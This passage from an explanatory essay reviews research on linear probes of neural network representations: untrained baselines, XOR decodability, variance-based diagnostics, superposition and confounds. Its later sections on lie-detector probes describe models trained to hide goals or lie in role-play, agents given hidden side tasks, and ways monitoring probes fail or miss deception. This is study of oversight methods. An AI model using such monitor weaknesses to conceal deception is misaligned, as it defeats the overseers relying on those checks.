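Each term has an average value of z(x), so the readout is a sample mean. Its expected squared error is the variance of one term divided by d, which is at most K²R²/d. With K = 1 and R = 2, 400 random features are enough to bring the expected squared error down to 0.01, and 4,000 are enough for 0.001.

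This argument doesn't depend on training, so in a wide enough network, linear decodability need not reflect anything the network learned about the variable. But the theorem shows only that good probe weights exist, and the probe must still learn them from a limited number of examples. For some variables, R may also be so large that no practical network is wide enough.

### Untrained networks

Researchers can check how much this matters for a particular network by running the same probe on an untrained copy. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared LSTMs trained on several tasks with an untrained one whose weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running memory. The probes predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 finer labels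 that describe how each word combines with its neighbours. They had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they were not linear.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the first layer above the word embeddings. The trained network is a pair of language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, trained on 63 million sentences. The lookup table assigns each word its most common label.

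| Share of labelled sentences used | Part of speech: lookup | Part of speech: untrained | Part of speech: trained | Supertag: lookup | Supertag: untrained | Supertag: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network is only 3 points behind on parts of speech and about 8 behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, it is more than 20 points behind on both and does worse than the lookup table.

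Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's vectors contain information about nearby words, and that a probe with enough examples memorises which combinations of words go with which labels. They therefore trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and the untrained network did better than every trained one. Better access to neighbouring words can't explain why the trained networks did better at tagging, so training must have made syntax itself easier to read. The randomly initialised version of ELMo also had much of the trained network's advantage over plain embeddings.

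Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation networks is better than the second for predicting parts of speech. The untrained LSTM showed the same pattern, with 93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second. The pattern may therefore come from the architecture rather than from training.

Comparing a probe's score with an untrained baseline shows how much the network's training raised the score, but the gain depends on how much labelled data the probe is trained on. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the gain for the same network and variable was 3 points with one amount of data and 20 with another.

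### Layers that mostly repeat their input

A probe does well on an untrained network partly because the network's activations still carry the input. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025) isolates this effect by probing a network that only copies its input. The networks in the study received noisy signals from two groups of 50 simulated neurons. In one task, both groups responded to the same stimulus, and the network had to estimate it. In the other, each group responded to a different stimulus, and the network had to estimate the sum.

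The best strategy is to give more weight to the more reliable group. A Bayesian observer would do this by computing the posterior, the probability of each possible stimulus value given the signals. The networks were trained to output only a single estimate, but nonlinear probes could decode the posterior from their 200 hidden units. Earlier work had taken such results as a sign that networks learn to represent probabilities without being trained to.

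However, other decoders could reconstruct the input from the same hidden units, and most of the networks kept nearly as much information about the input as the copying network did. The posterior is a function of the input, so a strong probe can compute it from these hidden units, just as it could from any layer that keeps all the information about the input.

A network that keeps its input could still encode the posterior, since a layer of 200 units has room for 100 input signals and for something computed from them. Linear probes provide a more informative test, although they predicted only the posterior's variance, which measures how uncertain the network should be. Starting with small random weights usually leads to more structured learning, but in networks that started this way, training did not consistently make the variance easier to read than it was from a plain copy of the input.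 Networks that started with larger weights did somewhat better. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations*, an abstract from the same line of work, describes the networks' computations as "akin to input re-representation".

### Decoding XORs of unrelated features

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one also has a limit, because training can make a variable readable even when the network has no apparent use for it. Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reported a case of this, which he had set out to disprove. He took statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He ran them through LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023, and saved the fourteenth layer's vector for the final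 full stop. He then trained linear probes on three variables: whether the statement starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether exactly one of these is true.

The third variable is the XOR of the first two and has no obvious use for a language model, but the probe for it had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Marks got the same result with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". A linear probe that can read only the two original variables gets at most 75% on their XOR, so the activations must also contain some nonlinear combination of the two.

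Random features alone do not seem to explain this. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still decode "Alice" and "not", but they reached no better than 75% accuracy on their XOR. Fabien Roger replied with an experiment on small random networks in which XORs became readable only if the input repeated each feature many times.

Other replies suggest the effect isn't universal. One person tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a different model and got no higher than 75%. Others found that Pythia-70M, a very small language model, scored above 75% only at its last layer and at one saved training stage. Some of Marks's control probes also scored well below 50%, which should not happen with independent data. He attributed this to his small dataset, in which any pattern over-represented in the training set is under-represented in the test set. To check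 this, he reran the probes on 10,000 new inputs.

A commenter called Hoagy suggested that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. If the difference is consistent, a probe can detect it in thousands of dimensions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a more definite mechanism. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

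so a linear probe that can read a, b and their AND can also read their XOR. The paper constructs a layer from which a linear probe can approximately read the AND of any two of m variables, provided that few of them are active at once. Each neuron responds when at least two variables in some random subset are active. To read a AND b, the probe averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both a and b. The layer needs only about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million variables, that is about 10,000 neurons for 500 billion pairs. Nobody has shown that LLaMA-2-13B works like this, but the construction shows that a layer could make huge numbers of combinations readable without devoting a neuron to each.

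Marks's data also suggest something about how the representation is organised. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, the second is the direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In his plots, "not" lay along the first component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. Probes were about equally accurate for all three, although the XOR accounted for much less of the variance.

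That difference in size affects how well probes generalise. Suppose a probe learns to detect a from examples in which b is always absent. In these examples, a and a XOR b always agree, so the probe uses both. If each is coded as 1 or −1, and their sizes in the activations are p and q, along perpendicular directions, then the smallest-weight probe that fits the examples gives each direction a weight proportional to its size. Its score is therefore proportional to p²a + q²(a XOR b). When b is present, a XOR b has the opposite sign to a, and the score becomes (p² − q²)a. If p and q are equal, the score is always zero and the probe performs at chance. If p is twice q, the score has the right sign and is three-fifths as large as before, so the probe still classifies every example correctly. Marks was puzzled that probes often generalise to new kinds of text even though XORs are readable. Rohin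 Shah replied that this is much less surprising if the basic features are larger than their XORs.

### Predicting the representation from the variable

Kutluozen and colleagues measure this kind of dominance by turning the probe round. They define a network as a linear world model of a set of variables z if its representation has the form

f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where z̃ is z after rescaling to make its entries uncorrelated with a variance of 1, μ is a constant vector, and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with z̃. The total variance of the remainder may be at most σ² times the variance that comes from z̃. If σ² is zero, the representation is just a stretched, rotated and shifted copy of the variables. If σ² is 0.25, the variables account for at least 80% of the representation's variance. Linear decodability requires much less, because the remainder can be enormous as long as a probe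 can avoid it.

They propose three diagnostics.

**Reverse predictivity** is the share of the whole representation's variance (R-squared) that a linear function of the variables explains. Suppose a representation has 100 independent entries of equal variance, and two of them are the variables of interest. A linear probe recovers both variables exactly, so the forward R-squared is 1, but the reverse R-squared is only 0.02.

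A linear function of r variables varies along at most r directions, so it can't explain more variance than the first r principal components do. Because this sets an upper limit on the reverse score, Kutluozen and colleagues also report the score as a share of that limit.

**Spectral concentration** measures how closely the leading components themselves follow the variables. One rescales the first r components to equal variance, then averages the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the variables explains.

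**Transfer** is a probe's success under conditions that differ from those in its training data, such as a new drawing style.

Their simulation used two hidden coordinates, which described a point in a square, and a fixed set of 256 random cosines turned each point into the input. They compared the random networks with networks trained to report the coordinates through a linear readout, some of them with weight decay. At a width of 1,024, the forward R-squared was 1.000 for both random and trained networks. The reverse R-squared was about 0.2 for random networks, 0.78 after training without weight decay, and 0.99 after training with it.

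The effect of weight decay makes sense because reading a variable from a low-variance direction requires large readout weights. Penalising those weights favours representations in which the coordinates account for more of the variance. Without the penalty, training did not favour this change, since the network could already output the coordinates perfectly. How far a variable dominates a representation therefore depends on details of training that the forward score does not reflect.

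The other diagnostics separated the networks less well at this width. In the random network, spectral concentration was 0.71, and a probe trained on the middle of the square still had an R-squared of 0.89 outside it. The random network's two leading components held about 25% of its variance, so its reverse score could not exceed about 0.25. Its actual score of about 0.2 was roughly four-fifths of that ceiling. Its leading directions mostly followed the coordinates, but hundreds of other directions also had substantial variance, which the share of the ceiling alone does not show.

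### DINOv3 on drawn scenes

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels. They generated scenes with four people and two animals, each with a horizontal position and a depth, which gives 12 variables. They made each scene in an underwater style and a Western style, with the same layout. The table shows results for the model's 768-entry summary vector, averaged over the two styles, alongside results for the same architecture with random weights.

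| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R-squared, fixed penalty on the probe | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R-squared, penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R-squared | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R-squared as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation of predicted and true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

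The 12 positions explain less than a fifth of the variance in the vectors, and less than a third of what they could explain, even though the forward R-squared is 0.88. Researchers often cite forward scores like this as evidence of a linear representation. Training clearly made a difference, since the reverse score is about nine times that of the untrained network. The forward comparison depends heavily on how the penalty on the probe's weights is set. The untrained network's activations vary much less, so the probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty therefore lowers its score. Choosing the penalty separately for each network doubled the untrained score.

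Random features did not make everything readable at this width. With the fixed penalty, the untrained network had a forward R-squared of 0.41 for the positions of the people but only 0.17 for those of the animals, who take up less of the picture. The trained network had values of 0.89 and 0.87.

Kutluozen and colleagues regard the transfer between styles as the strongest sign that DINOv3 has learned position itself. This evidence seems weaker than the reverse scores. Even after they rescaled the probe's output to suit the new style, the R-squared was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, transfer was almost as good in the untrained network (a correlation of 0.31) as in the trained one (0.34). For ResNet-50, transfer was better in the untrained network.

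The positions were easier to decode from larger models but explained a smaller share of the variance in their representations, possibly because larger models represent more besides the positions. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the forward R-squared rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while the reverse R-squared fell from 0.26 to 0.17. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, such as whether the person is smiling, the trained models reached 28–36% of their ceiling and the untrained ones 7–11%.

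### High scores without learning, low scores despite structure

On some simpler datasets, the untrained networks had higher reverse scores than the trained ones. For dSprites, a set of images of single plain shapes, DINOv3 had a reverse R-squared of 0.61 before training and 0.09 after. For 3D Shapes, which shows one coloured object in a room, it had 0.67 before and 0.11 after. A few variables such as position, size and colour determine most of the pixels in such pictures, and on 3D Shapes they explain 84% of the variance of the raw pixels. A random network that stays close to its input therefore also has a high reverse score. For this reason, Kutluozen and colleagues treat high scores on the diagnostics as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model.

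A low score does not rule out that a representation is organised around a variable, because the score depends on how the variable is coded. Suppose a representation consists only of the cosine and sine of an angle, so that the vectors form a circle. If the researcher codes the angle as a number from −180 to 180 degrees, it linearly explains only 30% of the variance, because a straight line fits a circle poorly. If she codes it as a cosine and a sine, it explains 100%. In the real experiments, the coding changed whether the trained or the untrained network had the higher reverse score for two of six combinations of model and dataset.

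Rare variables score low too. If a network adds a fixed vector whenever a text is in Welsh, and 1% of texts are, the vector produces about one twenty-fifth of the variance it would produce for a property of half the texts. The network might still depend on it completely when processing Welsh. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures undervalue variables that are curved, rare or confined to low-variance directions. A low score does show that these variables, coded this way, do not account linearly for most of the representation's variance.

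### Linear representations that defeat a linear probe

The opposite failure occurs when a network represents variables linearly but a linear probe can't read them. This can happen under superposition, when a representation holds more concepts than it has dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. In a linear representation, each concept adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the concept's strength. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each of those strengths.

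A network might represent three concepts in two dimensions with the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The concepts' strengths, z₁, z₂ and z₃, lie between 0 and 1, and at most two are above zero at once. A probe must classify whether z₁ is above 0.5.

1. If the strengths are 0.6, 1 and 0, the representation is (0.1, 0.87), and the answer is yes.
2. If they are 0.6, 0 and 1, the representation is (0.1, −0.87), and the answer is again yes.
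3. The point halfway between these is (0.1, 0). It is the representation when the strengths are 0.1, 0 and 0, and the answer is no.

If two points lie on the same side of a straight line, the point halfway between them does too, so no linear probe can classify all three points correctly. The representation still determines the strengths exactly, because the three vectors divide the plane into three wedges, and each wedge contains the mixtures of one pair of concepts. A nonlinear probe can identify the wedge and then solve for the two strengths.

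A linear probe can even look perfect on such data. Suppose that the first and third concepts never occur together in the probe's training or test examples. A linear probe can then detect whether z₁ is above 0.5 by checking whether z₁ − z₃ is above 0.5. This is always right, because z₃ is zero whenever z₁ is not. If the two concepts later occur together with random strengths, the same probe finds only a quarter of the cases in which z₁ is above 0.5. Testing on ordinary held-out examples would not reveal this problem, because they contain the same combinations of concepts as the training data.

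Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found this kind of failure in simulations with far more concepts, up to 500. They withheld some combinations of concepts from training and used them for testing. A linear probe was about 83% accurate on these new combinations. Another method searches, separately for each vector, for a small set of active concepts that would reproduce it. This method was 92% accurate, even though it first had to learn the concepts' vectors from data. When given the true vectors, it was about 97% accurate.

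Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions linear and nonlinear reading need when at most k of m concepts are active at once. Nonlinear reading needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. Linear reading needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and on the order of k² log m is enough. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million concepts, of which 100 are active. Without their constants, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear reading and at least about 20,000 for linear reading. A typical language model has 4,096, which falls between the two, but the unknown constants could change these figures a lot. Garg and colleagues' bound also requires the probes to work for every possible combination of k concepts, whereas a probing experiment needs them to work only on most of its inputs.

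There is less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification datasets, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' search averaged 95.8% accuracy with activations from Gemma-2-2B, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary linear probe. These tests did not withhold any combinations of concepts, and the researchers know of no public natural-language benchmark that does. The search also depends on good estimates of the concepts' vectors, which became poor in simulations with thousands of concepts. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding such vectors, also failed. In their published abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this failure to the autoencoders' fast, single-pass way of inferring which concepts are active, but in a revised version of the paper they attribute it mostly to the vectors the autoencoders learn.

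A linear probe can decode a concept perfectly even when its direction differs from the vector that the concept adds to the representation. In an example like one from Garg and colleagues, let "cat" add (1, 0) and "happy" add (1, 1). The right probe for "cat" is (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" vector and 0 with the "happy" vector. This probe points 45 degrees away from the "cat" vector. A probe's direction depends on the other variables it must filter out as well as the one it decodes, so a perfect score doesn't show which way the representation moves when the decoded variable changes.

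### A limited amount of variance

The shares of variance that uncorrelated variables linearly explain add up to at most 100%, so at most ten such variables can each explain a tenth of a representation's variance, and if one explains 60%, the rest can explain at most 40% between them. Linear decodability has no comparable limit. In a vector with 4,096 independent entries of equal variance, a linear probe can read every entry perfectly, though each accounts for only about 0.02% of the variance. A forward R-squared of 1 therefore doesn't distinguish any entry from the other 4,095. Similarly, 100 independent, evenly split yes-or-no features have 4,950 pairwise XORs, all uncorrelated with one another. A network might make many of these XORs linearly readable, but only a few could each account for a large share of the variance.

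A comparison with an untrained network can't settle whether a variable organises a representation, because training could raise a probe's accuracy from 60% to 99% by adding a single faint direction. Reverse predictivity would detect that the direction is faint, but it can't show on its own that training was responsible, since the untrained networks also score highly on dSprites and 3D Shapes. The claim that training made position a main axis of DINOv3 therefore requires both a clear gain over random weights and a large share of the variance. DINOv3 shows the gain on the drawn scenes, but position doesn't account for a large share of the variance there.

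## Whether the probe found the intended variable

Kutluozen and colleagues generated the drawn scenes for DINOv3 themselves, so they could control which other properties varied with a figure's position. Researchers who probe language models rarely have that much control. The sentences they label true, grammatical or advanced usually differ from the rest in other ways too, and a probe learns to use anything in the vectors that predicts the labels. It can therefore succeed without the intended variable if another property, called a confound, varies with the labels.

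### A probe that reads only the confound

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, so she collects 500 of each. Most of the true ones come from an encyclopedia, and she writes most of the false ones herself in a plainer style. Style matches the label for 475 statements of each kind, so a probe that detects only style is 95% accurate. It does equally well on held-out statements from the same collection, because they have the same mix of styles. In a second collection, where 95% of the true statements are plain and 95% of the false ones are encyclopedic, the same probe is only 5% accurate, while a probe that detected only truth would do equally well on both collections.

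A control with random labels does not expose the problem, because a probe can use a confound without memorising anything. Style doesn't predict random labels, so the style probe scores about 50% on them, and its selectivity is 45 points, close to the maximum of 50. Comparing the score with that of a probe on an untrained network doesn't help either if training made style easier to decode.

### Confounds that cannot raise accuracy

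One might expect a probe to ignore a confound when the intended variable is perfectly readable, since the confound then can't improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this is wrong for max-margin probes, which put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. (Logistic regression without a penalty on its weights approaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough on separable data.)

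Let the first entry of a representation carry truth and the second carry style, and let the training data contain four kinds of example.

| Label | Truth entry | Style entry |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 |
| True | 3 | −1 |
| False | −1 | −1 |
| False | −3 | 1 |

The truth entry alone is enough to classify every example, and the boundary that uses only that entry is 1 away from the nearest examples. If the probe gives the two entries equal weight, all four kinds of example are 1.41 from the boundary, and no other boundary is farther from its nearest examples. The max-margin probe therefore gives style as much weight as truth. It gives a score of zero to a new true statement with a truth entry of 1 and a style entry of −1, and it mislabels one with 0.5 and −1, although the truth entry has the right sign in both.

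In the general result, the confound only has to separate the examples nearest the boundary of the clean probe. It can give the wrong label for all the others, as style does in the second and fourth rows. Kumar and colleagues assume that the variable and the confound occupy separate entries, which should make it easy for a probe to use one without the other. But their lemma shows only that the confound's weight isn't zero, and a tiny weight would rarely change a prediction.

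They also propose a way to measure the damage. The minority group consists of the examples in which the confound points to the wrong label, such as the 50 statements in the first collection whose style is misleading. If A is the probe's accuracy on this group, and A* is the accuracy there of a clean probe, trained on data in which the confound never varies, then

spuriousness score = |1 − A / A*|

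If the ordinary probe classifies 30% of the minority group correctly and the clean one classifies 90% correctly, the score is 0.67. The ordinary probe's overall accuracy could still be above 95%, because the minority group is 5% of the data.

### Three types of reasoning or three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a case in which the confound and the label always agree. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets. LogiQA 2.0 represented deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge (science questions) represented inductive reasoning, and αNLI, which asks for the better explanation of two observations, represented abductive reasoning. A linear probe on layer 32 of the model's 40 layers identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the name of the dataset necessarily scored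 100% too, because each type of reasoning was represented by a single dataset.

Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict each vector from its source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction from the vector. Probes on the remainder scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

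This conclusion doesn't follow, because the fall to chance was almost certain in advance. Subtracting everything that the dataset's name predicts gives the three groups the same average vector. A linear probe that minimises cross-entropy then does best by setting its weights to zero and guessing. If the network did have a direction for deductive reasoning, the subtraction would have removed it too, because all the deductive questions came from LogiQA. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove genuine signal, and they leave subtracting only option count and response length to future work.

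Another of their tests is more informative. LogiQA and ARC-Challenge questions both have four options, while those in αNLI have two. With αNLI left out, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't explain its success. LogiQA's passages and ARC's science questions also differ in vocabulary and subject, either of which could. (Sahoo and colleagues report that option count alone predicts the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy. It should reach 66.7%, by getting every αNLI question right and calling all the others deductive.)

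They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The intended description was the closest match only 42.5% of the time, which suggests that the model reasons in much the same way on all three datasets, though similarity to a hand-written description is a crude measure. Overall, the experiment shows that the probe's 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate types of reasoning, but showing that the network fails to distinguish them would require questions of different types from the same dataset.

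### Language proficiency in new corpora

When several datasets contain each label, a researcher can train on some and test on another. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, did this with 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay had a level on the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on the vectors that seven models produced from the essays. They measured success by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance-level agreement.

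When the training and test essays came from the same mixture of corpora, the probes averaged 0.587. A baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446. On a corpus not used in training, the probes averaged 0.379 and the baseline 0.336, so the probes' advantage fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

The corpora differ in level. In the Italian corpus, 775 of 806 essays are at A2 or B1, whereas in one of the English corpora 373 of 488 are at B2 or above. A probe that identified the corpus and guessed its typical level would therefore do fairly well on the mixture, but this would not help it rank essays within a new corpus.

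Some of the fall may have other causes. One corpus takes its levels from the course each learner attended, and another from pairwise comparisons by 37 judges, so the same essay might get different labels in the two. Five of the seven languages each occur in only one corpus, so leaving out that corpus also removes the language. Not every probe did badly, since a linear probe on a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 0.520 on new corpora at its best layer, compared with 0.640 on the mixture. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan have good evidence that their probes relied heavily on properties of particular corpora, but a better-trained probe might still find a general dimension of proficiency in the same vectors.

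### Grammaticality in 25 models

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, designed their study with confounds in mind. They tested 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on minimal pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Their mass-mean probe, about as simple as a linear probe can be, subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences from that of the grammatical ones and classifies new sentences by their position along the resulting direction. They count a probe as successful on a dataset if it is significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points.

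| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of error or sentence template | Fit on examples from linguistics publications, test on 67 sets of minimal pairs | Success on 13% of sets in the smallest model, 94% in Qwen3-14B |
| Differences unrelated to the error | Probe the word just before the error appears | No signal beyond noise |
| Probability of the sentence | Fit on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones | Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points |
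| Plausibility | Fit on plausible sentences, test on implausible ones | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average |
| General acceptability | Subtract the directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties | Success hardly changed |

The probability test is the strongest of these because it reverses the confound. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and should have scored below 50% on ordinary pairs. The acceptability results are less clear. Probes fitted to grammaticality also succeeded on 11.2% of the tests of other properties, compared with 55.9% of the tests on other grammatical datasets. Li and Kim accept that their direction mixes some general acceptability with grammaticality.

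The design does not fully rule out that the probes detect local surprise rather than grammaticality. An ungrammatical sentence made of common words can be fairly probable overall and still contain a word that the model did not expect at that point, so making the ungrammatical sentences more probable than the grammatical ones may not remove this cue. The probes' success on implausible sentences is some evidence against this explanation, because those sentences contain unexpected words whether or not they are grammatical.

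The controls are much more convincing than the accuracy, which averaged only 66.6% for successful English probes in the five models with the clearest results. Probes fitted to English also transferred to other languages, with little loss in the Llama models and a large loss in two others. Li and Kim conclude that grammaticality is a major dimension of the representational space in some models. The transfer results are good evidence of a shared direction, but they don't show how much of the vectors' variance lies along it.

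### Truth probes and negated sentences

More variables can be confused with truth than with grammaticality. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe, a small neural network, and trained it on LLaMA-30B's vectors for statements on several topics. The probe was 81–83% accurate on a new topic, scientific facts, depending on the layer. It was only 37–41% accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

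A score that far below 50% means the probe had learned something that often predicts the wrong label for negated sentences. It might, for example, have detected whether a sentence mentions things that belong together, such as the earth, orbits and the sun. A probe that detected only this would have scored about 18%, so it can explain only part of the result. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

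Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a truth probe might find instead, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia". They argue that researchers can't rule out all of these, because they must train the probe on statements whose truth nobody disputes, which are usually also commonly believed and easy to look up. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that the same kind of probe also does poorly on statements written by a language model.

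### Lie detectors and role-play

Later truth probes include negated sentences in their training data, but other confounds remain. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier linear probes, and an adapted version of one, on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant.

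In the first test, true answers came after an ordinary system prompt and false ones came after the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second, both kinds of answer came after the character's prompt. In the third, the true answer broke an instruction and the false one followed it. The model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the answers in the wrong order.

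| What the probe's training data contained | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
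| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the third test, and the exception ranked answers in the wrong order on the first. The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, who added training questions with an order to give the false answer, so that the obedient answer is not the true one. Its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, since they chose the training data to separate obedience from truth. Its 0.976 on the second test is better evidence that it detects truth, because the characters did not appear in its training data. The new probe is linear like the others, so a linear direction that separates true answers from false ones was available to the earlier probes, but they had mostly learned a different one.

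A probe that passes tests for known confounds may still have found the wrong variable. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect when von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from obedience, the likelihood of the answer and a character's private belief, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

A transfer test can also contain the same confound as the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. Every lie came in response to the same role-play template, and the honest answers to short, direct questions, so a probe that recognised the template would transfer to the other subjects. *Rift* acknowledges this and suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another.

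Even a probe that perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without stating anything false.

### Probes as monitors

A company that wants to catch a model's lies may not care whether its probe detects dishonesty or something that reliably accompanies it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe for general misbehaviour could satisfy the weak hope. The style probe from the first example would also be a good monitor, as long as false statements were still written in a plain style.

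A probe may detect lies less accurately when conditions change. Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on models instructed to lie, then on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One kind acted on a belief that the user was a woman, for example by choosing feminine forms in French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The model's written reasoning mentioned the belief, which is some evidence that the denial was a lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for one trained on replies to "Did you lie?".

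Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest answers most of the time. Part of the failure was in the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. A monitor needs both a good ranking and a threshold that still works after deployment. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong in research. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the calibration code, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

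A monitor's usefulness also depends on how often the model lies. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a monitor with those corrected rates would catch about 73 of the 100 lies in 100,000 answers and raise 999 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alarms would be right. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a second check that takes more resources, but not if each alarm shuts something down.

Developers can narrow the task or broaden the training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after the fact raised it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they need to catch.

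In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had more success with one broad dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Many of these end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". These transcripts combine honest and dishonest first answers with honest and dishonest replies to the follow-up, so an earlier lie doesn't determine the label. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, so its results provide little evidence about linear decodability.

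The probes were tested on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. Steps before the hidden task began were labeled innocent, so a probe that only detected the hidden instructions would have raised false alarms on them. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors that saw only the agents' actions. The probes' lead is small, but they take far less compute to run.

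Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was a lie from one model and true from the other. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The text was identical, so the probe must have detected a difference between the models. That difference could have been whether a model's training had covered the goal, rather than whether the model was lying. A probe that detected training coverage would also have passed another of their tests, in which probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals. Dishonesty is the likelier explanation, because nothing obvious in the probe's own training data would have taught it to detect training coverage. Testing a model whose training covered the goal at length but did not instil it could help decide between the two explanations.

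Which of those explanations is correct always matters for the claim that a network represents its own dishonesty, but it matters for a monitor only if the explanations predict different probe outputs in deployment.

### Checks that exclude rival variables

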